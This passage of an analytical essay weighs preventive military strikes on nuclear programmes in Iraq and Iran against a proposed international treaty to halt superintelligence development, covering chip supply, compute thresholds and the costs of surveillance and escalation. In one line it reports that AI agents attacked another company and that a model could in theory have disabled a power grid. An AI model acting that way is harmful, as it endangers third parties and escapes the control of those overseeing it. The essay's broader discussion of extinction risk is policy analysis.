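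Iraq never got a bomb, but that may have depended on Saddam's unrelated blunder of invading Kuwait in 1990, nine years after the raid. He lost the war that followed, and UN inspectors then found and dismantled his secret programme. Fields thinks Iraq could otherwise have been able to make nuclear weapons by the mid-to-late 1990s. If he is right, the lack of an Iraqi bomb supports the raid's defenders less than it seems to.

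Farley observes in *Israel's Deadly Air Force Took out Saddam Hussein's Only Nuclear Reactor* that the raid gradually came to seem respectable, which probably made it easier for the United States and others to consider preventive attacks. A consequentialist has to count any later wars that this precedent made more likely, although nobody can say how many there were.

### The strikes on Iran

Iran's programme was much more advanced than Iraq's had been in 1981. Israel began bombing it on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three uranium-enrichment plants known to be operating, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026).

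The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, put Iran's uranium stockpile at 440.9 kilograms on the day the bombing began, some of it close to weapons grade. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency can no longer establish the stockpile's size, composition or location.

Iran may also have another enrichment plant. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a plant at Isfahan that Iran declared to the IAEA on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started and they have never seen it. They do not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material.

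The strikes could still have delayed an Iranian bomb by years, since Iran would need working equipment to enrich its uranium further. The length of the delay depends largely on the stockpile and the Isfahan plant, which inspectors cannot examine. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that strikes may halt a programme temporarily but can also drive it underground and create a false sense of security. There are few other cases from which to estimate the usual effect, because attacks on nuclear facilities are relatively rare, as Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* notes.

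Inspectors have since lost more access. In November 2025 the IAEA (2025) reported that they had returned to many of the undamaged facilities, but a second war began in February 2026 and hit nuclear sites again, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. By November, inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter.

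The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of "stonewalling" and say no technical obstacle prevents inspections. Iran's representative blamed the attacks for the situation (Najafi, 2025, *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*). Iran is responsible for keeping the inspectors out now, but the inspectors could verify the stockpile before the bombing, and anyone considering a policy of preventive attack has to allow for this kind of reaction.

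An Iranian official counted nearly 7,200 deaths across both wars, according to the state broadcaster Press TV (*623 children among nearly 7,200 killed in US-Israeli attacks on Iran*, 2026). That figure comes from one side and covers far more than the strikes on nuclear sites, but it shows that a narrow campaign against a weapons programme may widen. AlaaElDin and Singh (2026), in *Iran war escalation raises concern over civilian death toll*, report that Iran counted 18 dead after one night of American strikes in September 2026, including four people at a wedding.

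Neither war removed the need for an agreement. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reports that a June 2026 memorandum called for Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium and for the United States to waive sanctions. More fighting followed. Salem's *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (2026) reports that the two governments were talking again in November.

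### Inspections and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Iraq and Iran both joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. In return, they may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, under inspection. This arrangement can work without military strikes. Iran signed a further deal in 2015, and Fields writes that the IAEA had certified that Iran was complying when President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018.

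Inspections can also fail. Iraq was a member of the treaty throughout the 1980s, but inspectors did not uncover its secret weapons programme until it had lost a war. Its later resistance to inspection led the United States and Britain to bomb it in 1998. A country may admit inspectors only when it fears the consequences of refusing, so inspections can depend on the threat of force. But force seems more useful for getting inspectors in than for replacing them. Inspectors who entered Iraq after the war found its secret programme, while those in Iran lost track of the uranium after the bombing began.

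Yudkowsky regards the nuclear regime as an encouraging precedent. He recalls that some people in the 1940s and 1950s wrongly thought only a world dictatorship could stop every country from building nuclear weapons. Yet North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb despite sanctions. He puts its arsenal at about 50 weapons.

The world has survived that failure, but on Yudkowsky's premises it would not survive even one country building superintelligence, so an AI treaty would have to be much more reliable than the nuclear one. A treaty with a 2% chance of failing each year would have about a 67% chance (0.98^20) of lasting 20 years. That would not be a permanent solution, but for someone who expects superintelligence within a few years it would be far better than no delay, especially if researchers used the time to solve alignment.

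### Chips and uranium

Inspectors can measure how enriched a sample of uranium is, but the same AI chip can serve a hospital or help to train a superintelligence, so they would need to know what the chips were doing. At first, finding out would require continuing physical access. Scher, one of the proposed treaty's drafters, acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025) that benign and dangerous AI work are difficult to tell apart.

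The supply of AI chips is easier to control than uranium enrichment. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, relying on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, which makes it hard to hide. Iraq could try several methods of enriching uranium in secret, but a country cut off from this supply chain would struggle to make advanced chips of its own.

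The greatest difficulty is that the amount of computing needed keeps falling. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites an estimate that better algorithms reduce the operations required for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, training that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22, the level below which nobody monitors it, after

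$$\frac{\log 100}{\log 3} \approx 4.2\ \text{years}$$

Officials could lower the thresholds, but after about two and a half years a single chip could do what 16 do now, and officials would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not fall in this way. The drafters therefore want to ban both large training runs and research that makes training more efficient.

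They also assume that existing models are safe enough to keep using. This has become harder to believe since they published the draft in November 2025. OpenAI's agents have attacked another company, and Yudkowsky writes that Anthropic's Mythos could in theory have taken down the American power grid. If existing models are too dangerous, or can do much of AI research themselves, inspectors would also have to control how people run them, which the drafters concede would be more invasive.

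Destroying a data centre might achieve less than destroying an enrichment plant, because a trained model is a file that its owner can copy elsewhere before the strike. But if the coalition controlled the supply of chips, the owner would struggle to replace the computers needed to run or improve the model.

Chips are also far more valuable commercially than highly enriched uranium. Nvidia was worth $4.5 trillion when Yudkowsky wrote his 2026 essay. The treaty would let companies keep earning money from existing models but stop them from developing the more powerful ones for which they are building data centres. The companies would probably lobby hard against it, and a government that thought the danger exaggerated would have a strong incentive to cheat.

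### Weighing the costs

Iraq and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but North Korea has them. If North Korea stole chips and built a secret data centre, Yudkowsky would have the United States and China warn it to shut the data centre down, and destroy the site with conventional weapons if it refused. He doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, but he thinks fear of such a response should not stop countries from enforcing the ban.

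The risk of escalation can be compared with the risk of extinction. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, and ignoring those killed in the strike itself, an attack would have to reduce the probability of extinction by more than

$$\frac{\text{probability of nuclear war} \times \text{deaths in the war}}{8\ \text{billion}}$$

The results vary widely with the assumptions.

| Chance that the strike starts a nuclear war | Reduction needed if the war kills 100 million | Reduction needed if it kills 1 billion |
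|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 80,000 | 1 in 8,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 800 |
| 10% | 1 in 800 | 1 in 80 |

Suppose a data centre had a 20% chance of producing a superintelligence, which would have a 5% chance of killing everyone, and a strike had a 50% chance of permanently preventing this. The strike would reduce the risk by 0.5 percentage points, or one in 200. That would outweigh a 1% chance of a war that killed a billion people, but not a 10% chance. Someone who thought the superintelligence 95% likely to kill everyone would put the reduction at nearly one in ten and favour the strike in every case in the table. Estimates of the danger can therefore determine whether a state's strike is justified, though they make little difference to the case for a private attack.

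These figures are invented, and they leave out the possibility that a strike backfires, as the one on Osirak did. A strike that persuaded several other governments to start secret AI projects could increase the risk of extinction even if it destroyed its target and nobody retaliated. War can also harm bystanders. In June the IAEA (2026) reported that a drone had damaged an electrical installation at the Barakah nuclear plant in the United Arab Emirates, which then needed backup generators.

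The treaty is meant to deter countries so that no strike ever happens, which is why Yudkowsky wants the threat stated plainly. He cites the view that Hitler invaded Poland in 1939 partly because he mistook Britain's diplomatic language for weakness. But clear threats do not always deter. Israel has been committed since 1981 to keeping its regional enemies from getting nuclear weapons, and it has bombed reactors in two countries, yet Iran still built its enrichment plants. INSS observes that Israel's enemies learned from those raids and made their programmes harder to attack.

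A successful ban could also do harm. If more advanced AI would have saved a million lives a year through better medicine, a 20-year halt would lead to 20 million more deaths. To outweigh those deaths, the ban would have to reduce the probability of extinction by more than 0.25 percentage points. The draft would permit specialised medical AI, which should reduce the number of deaths, but nobody knows how much of the medical benefit would depend on the general systems it forbids.

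Surveillance is another drawback of the treaty. Yudkowsky says the ban would add little to what most people are forbidden to do, since few of them want to spend billions of dollars on an illegal data centre. But the draft's limit on unmonitored chips starts at about $500,000, roughly the cost of a well-funded university laboratory's cluster, and its research ban extends to teaching and publishing. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, monitor where they worked and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. The drafters think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the forbidden research, so most people would escape this scrutiny. The researchers would lose a good deal of freedom, and a government could misuse these powers against its critics.

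The drafters admit that their plan creates some risk of authoritarian rule, but argue that the present course creates more, because an aligned superintelligence could give one to ten people control of the most powerful technology in the world. This is a good reason for the ban if alignment is likely to succeed. But someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, whoever builds it, has little reason to fear that a few people will control it, and can justify the treaty's surveillance only as a way to prevent extinction.

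Governments can test the plan before taking on most of these burdens. MIRI proposes that the United States and China begin with a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, followed by secure communication between officials, notice of major training runs and trials of verification methods. The AI incident channel that the two countries agreed on in September 2026 resembles one of these early steps. The trials could show whether inspectors can reliably distinguish permitted from forbidden work before governments commit to military strikes based on inspections.
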